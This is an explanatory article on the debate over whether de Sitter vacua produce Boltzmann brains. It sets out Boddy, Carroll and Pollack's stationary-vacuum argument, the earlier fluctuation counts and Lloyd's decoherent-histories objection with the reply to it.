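# Boddy, Carroll and Pollack's argument that de Sitter vacua produce no Boltzmann brains

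## Why de Sitter space was thought to produce Boltzmann brains

A Boltzmann brain is an observer that forms by a random fluctuation out of thermal equilibrium, with memories of events that never happened. An ordinary observer arises through normal evolution from the low-entropy Big Bang. Since the early 2000s, cosmologists have worried that a universe that empties out and then expands forever at a constant rate, as ours may well do, will keep producing Boltzmann brains forever, making ordinary observers a vanishingly small fraction of all observers.

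Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2014), in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations*, argued that many such universes never produce Boltzmann brains. Working in the many-worlds version of quantum mechanics, they claim that an emptying universe of this kind settles into a quantum state that doesn't change with time, so nothing, including a brain, can fluctuate into existence. The view they opposed took its modern form in 2002, when Dyson, Kleban and Susskind, in *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant*, argued that an eternal universe of this kind would keep producing freak worlds. Two years later Albrecht and Sorbo, in *Can the universe afford inflation?*, extended the reasoning to a single brain.

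### Empty space with a temperature

In 1998 astronomers found strong evidence that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is a positive cosmological constant, Λ, which is a fixed energy density of empty space. Matter and radiation thin out as space expands, so in the long run only Λ remains. The geometry then approaches de Sitter space, the most symmetric solution of Einstein's equations with a positive Λ. In the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM (Λ plus "cold dark matter"), the universe has this future if Λ is constant.

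De Sitter space expands with a constant Hubble parameter, H = √(Λ/3), where Λ is the cosmological constant and the speed of light, Planck's constant and Boltzmann's constant all equal 1. Every observer is surrounded by a cosmological horizon at a distance of 1/H, roughly ten billion light-years for the Λ of our universe. Light emitted beyond the horizon never reaches the observer, because the space in between expands too fast. The region inside one observer's horizon is called a patch.

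Classically, a patch of de Sitter space just gets emptier and colder. But in the 1970s Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking used quantum mechanics to show that a de Sitter horizon, like the horizon of a black hole, has a temperature, T = H/2π. More precisely, a particle detector that is ready to record and placed in the de Sitter vacuum would register particles as if it sat in a bath of radiation at that temperature. For our universe T is about 10^-33 electronvolts, or 10^-29 kelvin, which is extremely cold but above zero.

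The horizon also has an entropy, S = 3π/GΛ, where G is Newton's constant. Entropy is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that look alike on the large scale, and for our Λ it is about 10^122. So a patch, much like a sealed box of gas, has a finite size, a finite entropy, a temperature above zero and endless time ahead of it.

A quantum state is the full description of a system, and the system's Hilbert space is the space of all the states it could be in. The dimension of that space is the number of states that can be perfectly distinguished from one another. When two systems are entangled, only the pair has a definite quantum state. Each system instead has a density operator, which gives the statistics of every measurement on that system. Physicists call the operator "reduced" when the system is part of a larger one.

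Decoherence is the loss of interference between alternatives when each becomes correlated with a different state of the environment. A billiard ball in a superposition of two places decoheres almost at once because each place leaves the surrounding air in a different state. In the many-worlds view, also called Everettian after Hugh Everett, the quantum state never collapses. It divides into equally real parts, called branches or worlds, that no longer interfere with each other.

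The Hartle-Hawking vacuum is the only well-behaved state of quantum fields in de Sitter space that shares all the symmetries of the space. In this vacuum, the reduced density operator of a single patch has exactly the form of a thermal state at temperature T. Both sides of the dispute accept this, but they disagree about whether a patch in such a state must fluctuate the way a warm gas does.

### Worlds out of equilibrium

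The argument that de Sitter space produces Boltzmann brains starts with an idea of Boltzmann's. A gas in equilibrium looks the same from one hour to the next, but its molecules keep moving, and very rarely they happen to form a more orderly arrangement. Orderly arrangements are a small share of the total, and that share shrinks exponentially as the entropy drops, so the probability of a dip in entropy of size ΔS is proportional to e^(-ΔS).

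In 1896 Boltzmann suggested that everything around us might be one such dip in entropy in an old, dead universe. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (Carroll 2017) recounts two objections. Arthur Eddington pointed out in 1931 that small dips are exponentially more common than big ones, so a universe that contains mathematical physicists by chance ought to be as disorganised as their existence allows. Richard Feynman told his undergraduates that if the order around us were a fluctuation, we should find disorder every time we looked somewhere new, which is not what we see.

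For most of the twentieth century, cosmologists could set this problem aside, because an expanding universe would either recollapse too soon for large fluctuations or thin out until nothing remained to fluctuate. A positive cosmological constant, Λ, brought the problem back because it leads to a permanent equilibrium at a nonzero temperature.

Dyson and colleagues treated the de Sitter patch almost literally as a box of gas. Their main premise is horizon complementarity, the hypothesis that one patch and its horizon form a complete quantum system, with nothing further to describe outside. They borrowed it from the theory of black holes, where string theorists had done well by using ordinary quantum mechanics to describe only the region on the observer's side of the horizon. They also assumed that Λ is a true constant of nature, so the de Sitter phase never ends, and that the patch evolves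 unitarily, which means that different states never merge into one. Under these assumptions, the patch spends nearly all of eternity in equilibrium, and fluctuations occasionally disturb it.

A system with finite entropy has discrete energy levels, and its quantum state therefore recurs. The state is a sum of terms, one for each level, and each term turns at a constant rate like the hand of a clock. All but a finite number of the terms contribute so little that they can be ignored. Any finite set of terms turning at constant rates eventually returns as close as you like to where it began, and so does the whole state. This is a Poincaré recurrence, and it takes a time of order e^S, where S is the entropy. The proof fails if the range of energies is continuous. Boddy and colleagues accept that recurrences happen in finite systems, and look for a way to avoid them in theories where the system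 is infinite.

The wait for one particular fluctuation is shorter, about e^(S - S'), where S' is the lowest entropy reached during the fluctuation. Dyson and colleagues were interested in a fluctuation to the start of inflation, the burst of very rapid expansion that most cosmologists place at the beginning of the Big Bang. They put the entropy there at around 10^10 and rounded the equilibrium entropy to 10^120, which gives a wait of about e^(10^120). They remarked that dismissing such times as unphysical might be "extreme temporal provincialism."

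A recurring universe could explain the Big Bang, since one would happen eventually, but inflation is a very unlikely way for it to produce a world like ours. They estimate that the matter we can observe has an entropy of about 10^100, so about e^(10^100) microscopic states are indistinguishable from our world at the large scale. Only about e^(10^10) of those can have grown out of an inflationary beginning. Traced backwards in time, any of the others dissolves into the thermal radiation of empty de Sitter space and never reaches a hot, smooth, dense start. Traced forwards, its history is one in which particles happen to come together into stars and planets that look misleadingly old. Each such history is wildly improbable, but there are so many more of them that they still account for nearly every appearance of a world like this one.

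Worlds that support life without looking like ours are even more common. Suppose the only difference were that the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, had a temperature of 10 degrees above absolute zero instead of 2.7. Under normal physics, that much extra heat in the early universe would have destroyed the fragile nuclei, so the element abundances would differ from those we measure. Some initial state still leads to this world, and one can always find it by running the world backwards in time. A hotter background has more entropy, so recurrences produce this world far more often than ours. An observer in a recurrent universe should therefore expect to find a 10-degree background, or something odder, along with an amount of helium that no theory could explain.

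Dyson and colleagues considered several ways to avoid this conclusion but found none satisfactory. An outside agent might have started the universe in a low-entropy state, but then only the first cycle would be normal, and an endless series of abnormal ones would follow. The system might also never explore most of its possible states, but they thought this very unlikely. They were left suggesting that the world has no true cosmological constant. Their argument counts "livable" universes, including abnormal ones that contain galaxies, and does not involve Boltzmann brains.

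### Down to a single brain

If the probability of a fluctuation that lowers entropy by ΔS is suppressed by e^(-ΔS), then fluctuations much smaller than a galaxy are more likely than galaxies. Albrecht (2003), in *Cosmic Inflation and the Arrow of Time*, asked what Boltzmann's scenario predicts for someone who knows only that they are sitting in a room that has existed for an hour. The most likely fluctuation that fits is the room alone, surrounded by chaos that destroys it when the hour is up. Albrecht and Sorbo argued that the most likely fluctuation consistent with everything you know is smaller still: just your brain, complete with "memories" of telescope images and satellite data, which appears briefly and dissolves again. They found what they called a paradox of this kind in the scheme of Dyson, Kleban and Susskind, because that scheme always assigns a higher probability to the fluctuation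 that leaves more entropy in place.

According to Carroll, a brain that forms like this would probably do so gradually. The radiation in an empty patch is almost all photons and gravitons, which do not stick together. Very rarely, a few energetic ones collide and make pairs of particles and antiparticles, most of which annihilate at once. Even more rarely, many such collisions happen close together and the products drift apart before they can annihilate, leaving matter that assembles piece by piece. Statistically, this build-up is the reverse of the brain's decay, so it takes just as long. Nothing connects the finished brain to past events, so it could clearly remember a birthday party that never took place.

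On Earth, evolution is a much better way to make brains than chance is, because the Earth, like the universe since the Big Bang, is far from equilibrium. Starting from equilibrium, though, chance would first have to produce a biosphere for evolution to work in, and that requires a vastly larger drop in entropy than producing one brain.

### Carroll's count

How many brains does this give? Carroll works it out roughly, and roughly is good enough. Treat the patch as a thermal gas in which each particle carries an energy of about T. The entropy of such a gas is about equal to the number of particles in it. To build a brain of mass M, the fluctuation has to use up M/T of them, so

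ΔS = M/T.

Suppose a working brain needs at least Avogadro's number of protons and neutrons, which is about a gram of matter, or roughly 10^33 electronvolts of energy. Dividing this energy by a temperature of 10^-33 electronvolts gives a ΔS of about 10^66, so brains appear at a rate of about e^(-10^66).

The same suppression can be derived from the horizon's entropy. A mass inside the patch pulls the horizon in slightly, by an amount that Albrecht and Sorbo take from Gibbons and Hawking. The lost area reduces the entropy by 2πM/H, which equals M/T. *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (2008) uses the same exponent, modelling a brain as a lump of mass M in the thermal bath. The lump's many possible internal arrangements raise the rate, but the paper finds that for brains like ours this effect is negligible compared with the suppression. According to *Black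 holes and up-tunneling suppress Boltzmann brains* (2021), calculations of quantum tunnelling also give e^(-M/T) for objects such as magnetic monopoles, though the case of black holes is somewhat controversial. All of these results assume an object much smaller than the horizon, as a brain in our universe is.

Carroll then compares two imaginary universes, each about as large as the part of ours that we can observe. Universe A lasts only as long as ours has lasted so far, around 10^18 seconds. Universe B lasts for a recurrence time, about e^(10^122) seconds. (Or years, or Planck times: a number that size hardly notices the change of unit.)

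Both contain the same ordinary observers, since those live only in the aftermath of the Big Bang. A low estimate of their number is about 10^11, the number of humans who have ever lived. Carroll's high estimate is 10^124, which assumes 10^24 stars with as many as 10^100 observers each, enough to include civilisations that run simulated minds.

For Boltzmann brains, multiply the rate by the volume and the lifetime. In universe A these factors supply roughly a hundred powers of ten, which does nothing against e^(-10^66), and the expected number of brains is zero for any practical purpose. In universe B the sum is

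e^(-10^66) × e^(10^122) ≈ e^(10^122),

because 10^66 is too small to make a dent in 10^122. Brains outnumber ordinary observers by a factor that the 10^124 cannot touch.

The result hardly depends on the exact inputs. Using a realistic brain mass of 1.4 kilograms raises ΔS to about 10^69, but the outcome is the same in both universes. The patch also doesn't have to last for a full recurrence, which takes about e^(10^122) years. The first brains should appear far sooner, after roughly e^(10^66) years, as long as the patch keeps moving through its possible arrangements. The result does depend on whether the universe lasts long enough and whether fluctuations happen in it at all. Boddy, Carroll and Pollack dispute that the fluctuations happen.

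The rule ΔS = M/T also explains why Albrecht and Sorbo thought inflation could solve the problem. Dyson, Kleban and Susskind had argued that when a region starts to inflate, its horizon encloses the entire universe, whose entropy then falls from 10^122 to 10^10. This made inflation extremely improbable. Albrecht and Sorbo instead treated the event as quantum tunnelling in one small spot while the rest of the patch stays in equilibrium. On their figures the seed could weigh a few thousandths of a gram or less, so it would reduce entropy less than a one-gram brain and be more likely to form, and it would produce a universe full of brains that have bodies and live on planets. They admitted that the two methods conflict, and that only a better understanding of quantum gravity would show which is right.

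### Why the count tells against a theory

Suppose our best theory predicts universe B. In the usual argument for rejecting the theory, we reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers in the universe. The probability that we would have the experience of ordinary observers is then the fraction of observers who are ordinary. This fraction is close to 1 in universe A and about e^(-10^122) in universe B.

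We use Bayes's theorem to multiply these likelihoods by each theory's prior probability, and a factor like that outweighs any sensible prior preference for B. A typical observer in B is a short-lived scrap of matter in cold, dark, empty space, but we see a sky full of galaxies and a microwave background that is still there when we check again.

Carroll thinks this argument is not quite right, since universe B would also contain vast numbers of fluctuated observers who see exactly what we see. He argues instead that such a theory undermines the evidence for itself. Both arguments lead to rejecting the theory. Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2015) report in *Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum* that the usual conclusion is that our universe cannot contain de Sitter regions large enough for fluctuations to dominate. That would be uncomfortable to conclude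 by reasoning alone, because ΛCDM with a constant Λ, the model that best fits astronomical observations, has just such a region in its future.

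## The argument that a stationary vacuum does not fluctuate

The usual count of Boltzmann brains treats a de Sitter patch as a warm gas. Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2014), in *De Sitter Space Without Quantum Fluctuations*, the first version of the paper whose title later gained the word "Dynamical", argue that this comparison fails. Their argument has four premises:

1. In many-worlds quantum mechanics, the quantum state is all there is. A brain fluctuates into existence only if the state changes so that a branch containing the brain forms.
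2. A stationary state does not change, so no such branch forms in it.
3. A patch in the Hartle-Hawking vacuum is stationary, and its thermal appearance does not conceal any changing branches.
4. In a universe with a positive cosmological constant, every patch approaches this vacuum, and does so far faster than brains would form.

A patch therefore produces at most a small, finite number of Boltzmann brains as it approaches the vacuum, and the rate then falls to zero.

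The first premise belongs to the many-worlds view. Other versions of quantum mechanics can reject it, for example by adding particles that move even when the wave function is stationary. The fourth premise assumes that whatever leaves a patch need not return. That is true for quantum fields on an expanding background, but not if the patch is a closed system with a finite number of states, as Dyson, Kleban and Susskind assumed.

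### Vacuum, Boltzmann and measurement-induced fluctuations

Physicists use "quantum fluctuation" loosely, and the second premise sounds absurd until one separates the meanings. In a 2015 summary of their argument, Boddy and colleagues distinguish three:

- A vacuum fluctuation is the nonzero spread of a quantity in a quantum state. It has measurable effects, such as a small shift in the energy levels of hydrogen, but it can exist although nothing changes in time.
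- A Boltzmann fluctuation happens when the microscopic state of a system moves and, by chance, reaches a more orderly arrangement.
- A measurement-induced fluctuation is the irregular series of results that someone gets by measuring a quantum system again and again.

Boddy and colleagues accept that the de Sitter vacuum has vacuum fluctuations but deny that it has Boltzmann or measurement-induced fluctuations, the two kinds that happen in time.

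A particle on a spring shows how a quantity can have a spread without changing. In its state of lowest energy, the ground state, its wave function is

ψ(x, t) ∝ e^(-iE₀t) e^(-E₀x²),

where x is the particle's position, t is time and E₀ is the lowest energy. (For a particle of mass 1, E₀ is half the frequency ω of the spring.) The second factor is a bell curve around x = 0 with a fixed width, which gives the position a variance of 1/(2ω). Time appears only in the first factor, an overall phase. This phase cancels out of the density operator |ψ⟩⟨ψ|, so it has no effect on any measurement. The particle has no definite position, yet nothing about it is different from one moment to the next.

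Let P be the projection operator for "the particle is on the right", which keeps the part of the wave function at positive x and discards the rest. Then ⟨ψ|P|ψ⟩ is the share of the state on the right, which is 1/2 by symmetry. In the many-worlds view, there is only the wave function, which covers both sides, and 1/2 is the probability of finding the particle on the right if someone measures its position. It is not the probability that the particle is already there before the measurement, or the fraction of time it spends there.

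Likewise, if P stands for "there is a brain here", ⟨ψ|P|ψ⟩ in the de Sitter vacuum is tiny but not zero. An outside observer who kept checking the vacuum for brains would eventually find one. The usual count treats ⟨ψ|P|ψ⟩ as the rate at which brains appear even when nobody is checking.

### What a measurement needs

Boddy and colleagues work through a simple measurement to show what has to be in place before results can fluctuate. The system is a qubit, which has two basic states, |+⟩ and |−⟩. The apparatus is a row of registers, each of which can read 0, + or −, and it starts out "ready", with every register at 0. Around them is an environment, such as the air in the room, in some state |e⟩. Initially none of these is entangled with the others:

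(α|+⟩ + β|−⟩) |000…⟩ |e⟩,

where |α|² and |β|² are the probabilities of the two results and add up to 1. The apparatus then interacts with the qubit, and the first register takes on the qubit's value:

(α|+⟩|+00…⟩ + β|−⟩|−00…⟩) |e⟩.

At this point the two alternatives can still interfere. But air molecules bounce differently off a register that reads + than off one that reads −, so the environment soon becomes correlated with the result:

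α|+⟩|+00…⟩|e₊⟩ + β|−⟩|−00…⟩|e₋⟩.

Once |e₊⟩ and |e₋⟩ are almost perfectly distinguishable, the alternatives have decohered and there are two branches.

To measure again, the experimenter resets the qubit to its original superposition and leaves the first register alone as a record. The second measurement fills the second register and splits each branch in two, giving four branches with registers ++, +−, −+ and −− and probabilities |α|⁴, |αβ|², |αβ|² and |β|⁴. After many rounds, a typical branch contains an irregular string of pluses and minuses, which is the measurement-induced fluctuation. The qubit was in the same state before every measurement and did not flip back and forth by itself.

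Each split also produces entropy. The entropy of the qubit and apparatus together is

S = −Tr(ρ log ρ),

where ρ is their reduced density operator and Tr, the trace, is the sum of its diagonal entries. If the two results are equally likely, S starts at 0 and is still 0 after the first interaction, because the environment has not yet become involved. Decoherence raises it to log 2, or about 0.69, and the second measurement raises it to log 4, or about 1.39. The entropy of the environment rises by the same amounts.

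Quantum evolution never merges different states, so no process can turn every possible state of a register into a correct reading of the qubit it measures. The register has to begin in a special ready state, which means that a measurement needs an apparatus that starts with low entropy.

A stationary universe can't supply one. Suppose the qubit, the apparatus and the environment together are in a state of definite energy E. Then time only multiplies the whole state by e^(-iEt), as it did for the particle on the spring, and a register at 0 never changes to +. A thermal state is a mixture of states of definite energy, so it doesn't change either. Its entropy is also already at the maximum, so a split that would raise it can't happen.

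This explains how the vacuum can have a temperature without fluctuating. A detector brought in from outside in its ready state would register particles only until it reached equilibrium, and then it would stop evolving. The vacuum contains no such detectors of its own. A black hole in otherwise empty space also has a horizon and a temperature, but it loses mass by radiating, so it isn't stationary. A detector in orbit around it would keep registering particles as the hole shrank and grew hotter.

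### Branches that a density operator can hide

The argument so far has treated the stationary state as the state of the whole universe. A de Sitter patch is only part of a universe, so its thermal density operator is a reduced density operator. Boddy and colleagues point out that this is a difficulty for their argument, because one can't tell from a reduced density operator which states occur on which branches.

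Their example is a qubit on three branches. Think of it as an electron's spin, which points up or down in the states |+z⟩ and |−z⟩ and sideways, in opposite directions, in |+x⟩ and |−x⟩. The full state is

(1/√2)|+z⟩|e₁⟩ + ½|+x⟩|e₂⟩ − ½|−x⟩|e₃⟩,

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are perfectly distinguishable states of the environment. The spin points up on a branch with probability 1/2 and sideways on two branches with probability 1/4 each. Leaving out the environment gives the reduced density operator

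ρ = ½|+z⟩⟨+z| + ¼|+x⟩⟨+x| + ¼|−x⟩⟨−x| = ¾|+z⟩⟨+z| + ¼|−z⟩⟨−z|.

The two expressions are equal because an even mixture of the two sideways spins gives the same statistics as an even mixture of up and down. Someone who had only the second expression would guess that there were two branches, neither with a sideways spin.

The reduced density operator can fail to show motion in the same way. In a vertical magnetic field, the electron's spin rotates about the vertical if it starts out horizontal. If the spin points east on one of two equally likely branches and west on the other, both spins rotate but always point in opposite directions, so the reduced density operator never changes.

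A patch could therefore have a stationary thermal density operator and still contain, on separate branches, moving gases that occasionally form a brain. If so, the conventional view that de Sitter vacua produce Boltzmann brains would be right.

Boddy and colleagues reply that in de Sitter space we don't have to guess what the density operator hides, because we know the full vacuum state. In complete de Sitter space, each patch has a counterpart beyond its horizon. Call the patch "north" and its counterpart "south". A field can vibrate in many patterns, or modes, each with its own frequency ω. For a free field with mass, the vacuum state of each pair of matching modes is

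√(1 − e^(-2πω/H)) × Σ e^(-πnω/H) |n⟩_N |n⟩_S,

where the sum Σ runs over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, n is the number of particles in the mode, and N and S stand for north and south. The full vacuum is the product of these states over all the modes.

In this state, a northern mode and its southern partner always contain the same number of particles. The northern patch looks thermal only because we ignore the south. The probability of n particles in a northern mode is then proportional to e^(-2πnω/H), which is the thermal distribution at the de Sitter temperature H/2π.

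We therefore know that the reduced density operator omits only the correlations that link the south to northern states with fixed numbers of particles. These northern states have definite energies and don't change. The two sides are also out of causal contact, so they can't interact and form new correlations. Boddy and colleagues conclude that a brain can't decohere from the rest of the state, and that the patch really is stationary.

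This is a good answer for the state they write down, which describes a free field and ignores the field's own gravity. But it depends on dividing the vacuum into states with fixed numbers of particles. The decoherent-histories form of quantum theory also allows divisions in which things move, and there is a separate dispute about whether anything happens in those.

### How a patch settles

Our universe contains galaxies, so it is not in the vacuum today. Boddy and colleagues use "cosmic no-hair" theorems to argue that it will reach the vacuum. According to these theorems, an expanding universe with a positive cosmological constant loses all its distinguishing features, or "hair", as matter and radiation leave each patch across the horizon.

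Robert Wald proved a classical version in 1983 for universes that are the same everywhere. According to *Theoretical Cosmology* (2019), his proof covers every such universe that keeps expanding, under broad conditions on the matter in it. De Sitter space is also stable against small disturbances of a general kind. Only partial results exist for a universe as lumpy as ours, and a region that collapses into a black hole is an exception.

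The quantum version came in two papers released simultaneously, Hollands's *Correlators, Feynman diagrams, and quantum no-hair in deSitter spacetime* (2010) and Marolf and Morrison's *The IR stability of de Sitter QFT* (2010). Both start with the vacuum, disturb the field within a bounded region of space and time, and calculate what local measurements would give much later. The average value of the field shrinks in proportion to e^(-Mτ), where τ is the time since the disturbance and M is the decay constant. Such disturbances can approximate any state that the theory builds on the vacuum, so Hollands concludes that essentially any state approaches the vacuum. The result also holds if the field interacts with itself, at every order of perturbation theory (the method of calculating interactions as a series of ever smaller corrections), and the interactions don't change M. Hollands treats only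 heavier fields explicitly, while Marolf and Morrison cover every mass above zero.

The decay constant depends on the mass m of the field:

M = 3H/2 if m > 3H/2,

M = 3H/2 − √(9H²/4 − m²) if 0 < m ≤ 3H/2.

A heavy field with m = 2H has M = 1.5H, so its deviation from the vacuum shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, every two-thirds of a Hubble time. A Hubble time is 1/H, or roughly ten billion years for our Λ. A field with m = H/2 settles more slowly. The square root is √2 × H, or about 1.414H, so M is about 0.086H and the same reduction takes nearly 12 Hubble times. Every known particle with a mass counts as heavy, because H corresponds to a mass of only around 10^-33 electronvolts.

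After 100 Hubble times, or about a trillion years, the heavy field's deviation has shrunk by a factor of about 10^65 and the light field's by about 5,000. Carroll estimates the wait for a brain at about e^(10^66) years. A stricter standard would count the patch as settled only once the deviation is down to e^(-10^66), as small as the rate at which brains supposedly form. The heavy field would meet that standard in a little under 10^66 Hubble times and the light field in about 10^67. Even over the longer time, the brain rate gives an expected number of brains in the patch that is effectively zero.

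This step has a gap, however. The theorems show that local measurements in a settling patch would give nearly the same results as in the vacuum. A reduced density operator contains the same kind of information, and the three-branch qubit shows that it can leave out what happens on the branches. Boddy and colleagues ruled out hidden branches by using the exact vacuum state of both sides, but they apply that conclusion, without a separate proof, to a patch that only approaches the vacuum.

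### Gravity has no mass to help it settle

The 2010 theorems apply only to scalar fields (fields with a single value at each point) that have mass. The graviton, the particle of the gravitational field, is massless. Setting m = 0 in the formula gives M = 0, which means no exponential decay. A free massless scalar field also has no vacuum with all the symmetries of de Sitter space, so there is no such state for it to approach. Boddy and colleagues use a massive scalar field as a stand-in for gravity and expect that a theorem for gravitons would give similar results.

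This has some support. Morrison (2013), in *On cosmic hair and "de Sitter breaking" in linearized quantum gravity*, constructed a fully symmetric vacuum for free gravitons and proved that local measurements approach their vacuum values at least as fast as e^(-2Hτ), which is faster than for a heavy scalar. But the proof leaves out the interactions that real gravitons have with matter and with one another. Other physicists had argued that such interactions produce effects that build up over time, and Morrison notes that the paper drew a "lively critique".

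The question was still open in 2025. *Confronting infrared divergences in de Sitter* (2025) argues that the apparent growth is not genuine for light or massless scalar fields. *Graviton propagator in de Sitter space in a simple one-parameter gauge* (2025), however, describes corrections from gravitons that can grow with time. It compares two calculations of how gravitons affect light, made in different gauges (mathematical descriptions that should lead to the same physics). The calculations agree on the pattern of growth but not on its size, so at least part of the result depends on the gauge. If gravity causes physical changes that keep building up, a patch never becomes stationary and the fourth premise fails. Theorems support the premise for massive fields, but it is still an extrapolation for interacting gravity.

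### Why there are still galaxies

In the standard account, galaxies grew from slight differences in density that began as quantum fluctuations during inflation, when space was nearly de Sitter. If the de Sitter vacuum doesn't fluctuate, it may seem that galaxies shouldn't exist.

Boddy and colleagues keep the standard account but change when the fluctuations become events. During inflation, they argue, the field that drives the expansion has only vacuum fluctuations. Its values have a spread, but no particular pattern of dense and thin regions exists yet. When inflation ends, the field's energy turns into a hot plasma of particles, a process called reheating. The motion of the particles depends on the large-scale pattern, so each possible pattern becomes correlated with a different state of the plasma, just as each reading of the register became correlated with a different state of the air.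 The patterns decohere, and the sky we see belongs to one of the resulting branches. The probabilities come from the same spread as in the standard calculation, so the predictions for the microwave background stay the same. Reheating also produces a great deal of entropy, unlike a permanent de Sitter vacuum, which produces none.

Boddy, Carroll and Pollack later revised the timing in *How Decoherence Affects the Probability of Slow-Roll Eternal Inflation* (2016). The expansion rate falls slightly during inflation, so space is not exactly de Sitter, and gravity weakly links long waves in the field to short ones. Building on an earlier calculation, they conclude that the waves we observe in the microwave background decohered during inflation, about ten Hubble times (a tiny fraction of a second) after they grew longer than 1/H. Any waves that haven't decohered by the end of inflation do so during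 reheating. The link between long and short waves vanishes when the expansion rate is exactly constant, so it does not disturb the pure de Sitter vacuum.

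## Objections about whether events occur inside a stationary state

Boddy, Carroll and Pollack's argument assumes that nothing happens in a state that doesn't change. Lloyd (2016) rejected this assumption in *Decoherent histories approach to the cosmological measure problem*. He argued that a stationary state can be a superposition of states that change over time, and that quantum theory often lets us describe the system in terms of those changing states.

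### How a stationary state can contain motion

Lloyd used the decoherent-histories form of quantum theory, which Robert Griffiths introduced in 1984. It assigns probabilities to sequences of events without requiring measurement, which suits cosmology because the universe has no outside observer.

A history is a list of events at successive times, each with its own projection operator. Take one history α with projections P₁ to Pₙ, another history α′ with projections P₁′ to Pₙ′, and a starting density operator ρ. Their decoherence functional is

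D(α, α′) = Tr(Pₙ … P₁ ρ P₁′ … Pₙ′),

where each projection already includes the system's evolution up to that time. If α and α′ are the same history, D is its probability. If they differ, D measures how much they interfere. A set of histories decoheres when D is zero, or nearly so, for every pair of different histories in it. The probabilities then add up in the ordinary way. When a particle passes through two slits to a screen, the history "through the left slit" interferes with "through the right slit", so neither gets a probability. Decoherent histories, in Griffiths's phrase, are the ones "we can talk about at the breakfast table."

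Lloyd's main example is an oscillator, such as a particle on a spring. Keep only its four lowest energy states, |0⟩ to |3⟩, and combine them into four "phase states":

|φ₀⟩ = ½(|0⟩ + |1⟩ + |2⟩ + |3⟩)

|φ₁⟩ = ½(|0⟩ − i|1⟩ − |2⟩ + i|3⟩)

|φ₂⟩ = ½(|0⟩ − |1⟩ + |2⟩ − |3⟩)

|φ₃⟩ = ½(|0⟩ + i|1⟩ − |2⟩ − i|3⟩).

The states |φ₀⟩, |φ₁⟩, |φ₂⟩ and |φ₃⟩ are like a clock hand at 12, 3, 6 and 9. In a quarter of the oscillator's period, |1⟩, |2⟩ and |3⟩ pick up factors of −i, −1 and i, which turns |φ₀⟩ into |φ₁⟩. Each further quarter-period turns |φ₁⟩ into |φ₂⟩, then |φ₂⟩ into |φ₃⟩, then |φ₃⟩ back into |φ₀⟩.

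Adding the four lines gives the ground state:

|0⟩ = ½(|φ₀⟩ + |φ₁⟩ + |φ₂⟩ + |φ₃⟩).

If the oscillator starts in its ground state, each phase has a probability of (½)² = ¼. Each history then moves on by one phase every quarter-period. There are four such histories, one for each starting phase. No two are ever at the same phase at the same time, so D is exactly zero between them and the set decoheres.

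The ground state as a whole stays the same because all four parts move at once, each taking the place of the next. We can also describe the oscillator by its energy, which gives a single history in which it stays in |0⟩ forever. Both descriptions follow the rules, but we can't combine them into one.

### Jumps in a thermal state

Lloyd's second argument concerns thermal states, which are closer to the case in dispute than an oscillator in its ground state. Suppose an oscillator of frequency ω exchanges photons with surroundings at temperature T, and that the surroundings quickly lose any trace of each exchange. The oscillator's density operator then obeys a Lindblad equation, the general equation for a quantum system that loses information to its environment. Lloyd shows that each short step of this evolution is equivalent to a weak measurement followed by an adjustment that depends on the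 result. The histories of those results decohere, and in them the oscillator jumps up and down between energy levels. The basic rate of upward jumps is e^(-ω/T) times that of downward jumps. In the thermal state the two kinds of jump balance, so the density operator stays constant even though the oscillator keeps jumping.

Lloyd argues that only the form of a system's state and its dynamics matter, not whether the system is thermal because it touches a heat bath or because it is entangled with something else, as a de Sitter patch is. But the dynamics differ. The oscillator jumps because it interacts with its surroundings, whereas a patch does not interact with its counterpart beyond the horizon. Lloyd's derivation also assumes that system and environment are uncorrelated at the start of each step, but in the de Sitter vacuum they are thoroughly correlated. The argument would be stronger if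 one part of a patch could act as the environment for another, as air does for a billiard ball. The free-field vacuum that Boddy, Carroll and Pollack wrote down can't settle whether this is possible, because its modes do not interact.

Lloyd has a simpler argument that avoids this difficulty. If a system always relaxes to the same state, and the events in a history are much further apart than the relaxation time, then any set of histories decoheres, because no trace of one event remains by the time of the next. Applied to de Sitter space, this makes the cosmic no-hair theorems count against the argument they are used to support. If a patch settles as they imply, histories that specify whether a brain is present at intervals much longer than the settling time should decohere. The probability of a brain at each of those times would be ⟨ψ|P|ψ⟩, the same tiny but nonzero value as in the usual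 count. Given enough time, nearly every such history would contain a brain.

### The appendix in the first version

Lloyd was answering the first version of the paper, from 2014, which had an appendix on decoherent histories. As he describes it, Boddy, Carroll and Pollack considered histories that begin in a stationary state, contain one event and end in a stationary state. For these histories

D(α, α′) = Tr(ρ_f P_α ρ_i P_α′)/Z,

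where ρ_i and ρ_f are the initial and final states and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The time of the event drops out of this formula, and the histories do not fully decohere.

Suppose we require the oscillator to be in the ground state at the end as well as at the start. If undisturbed, it is certain to end there. But a history that passes through one of the four phases and ends in the ground state has a probability of ¼ × ¼ = 1/16, so the four such histories have a total probability of only ¼. The missing ¾ comes from interference between them, so they no longer decohere, though they did when the final state was left open.

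Lloyd accepts the calculation but questions the set-up. He sees no reason to impose a fixed final state on an inflating universe, though some theories do give the universe one. He also asks why a history should contain only one event, since with two events D depends on the time between them. He gives a simple counterexample even with the initial and final states both fixed. At infinite temperature every state is equally likely, and D reduces to Tr(P_α P_α′) divided by the number of states, which is zero for any two different events.

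These objections succeed against the appendix, which showed only that one narrow class of histories fails to decohere. The final version of the paper has no appendix.

### The reply: too many histories

Boddy, Carroll and Pollack replied in 2015, having seen Lloyd's work before he released it. They repeat the phase-state example and agree that its histories decohere. They also agree that one could in principle define a decoherent set for a de Sitter patch in which some histories contain Boltzmann brains. But there are also decoherent sets in which the patch never changes. If appearing in a decoherent history were enough to make an event real, the number of observers in the universe would depend on which set we chose. They call this an "unacceptably subjective element" in a calculation that is supposed to be objective.

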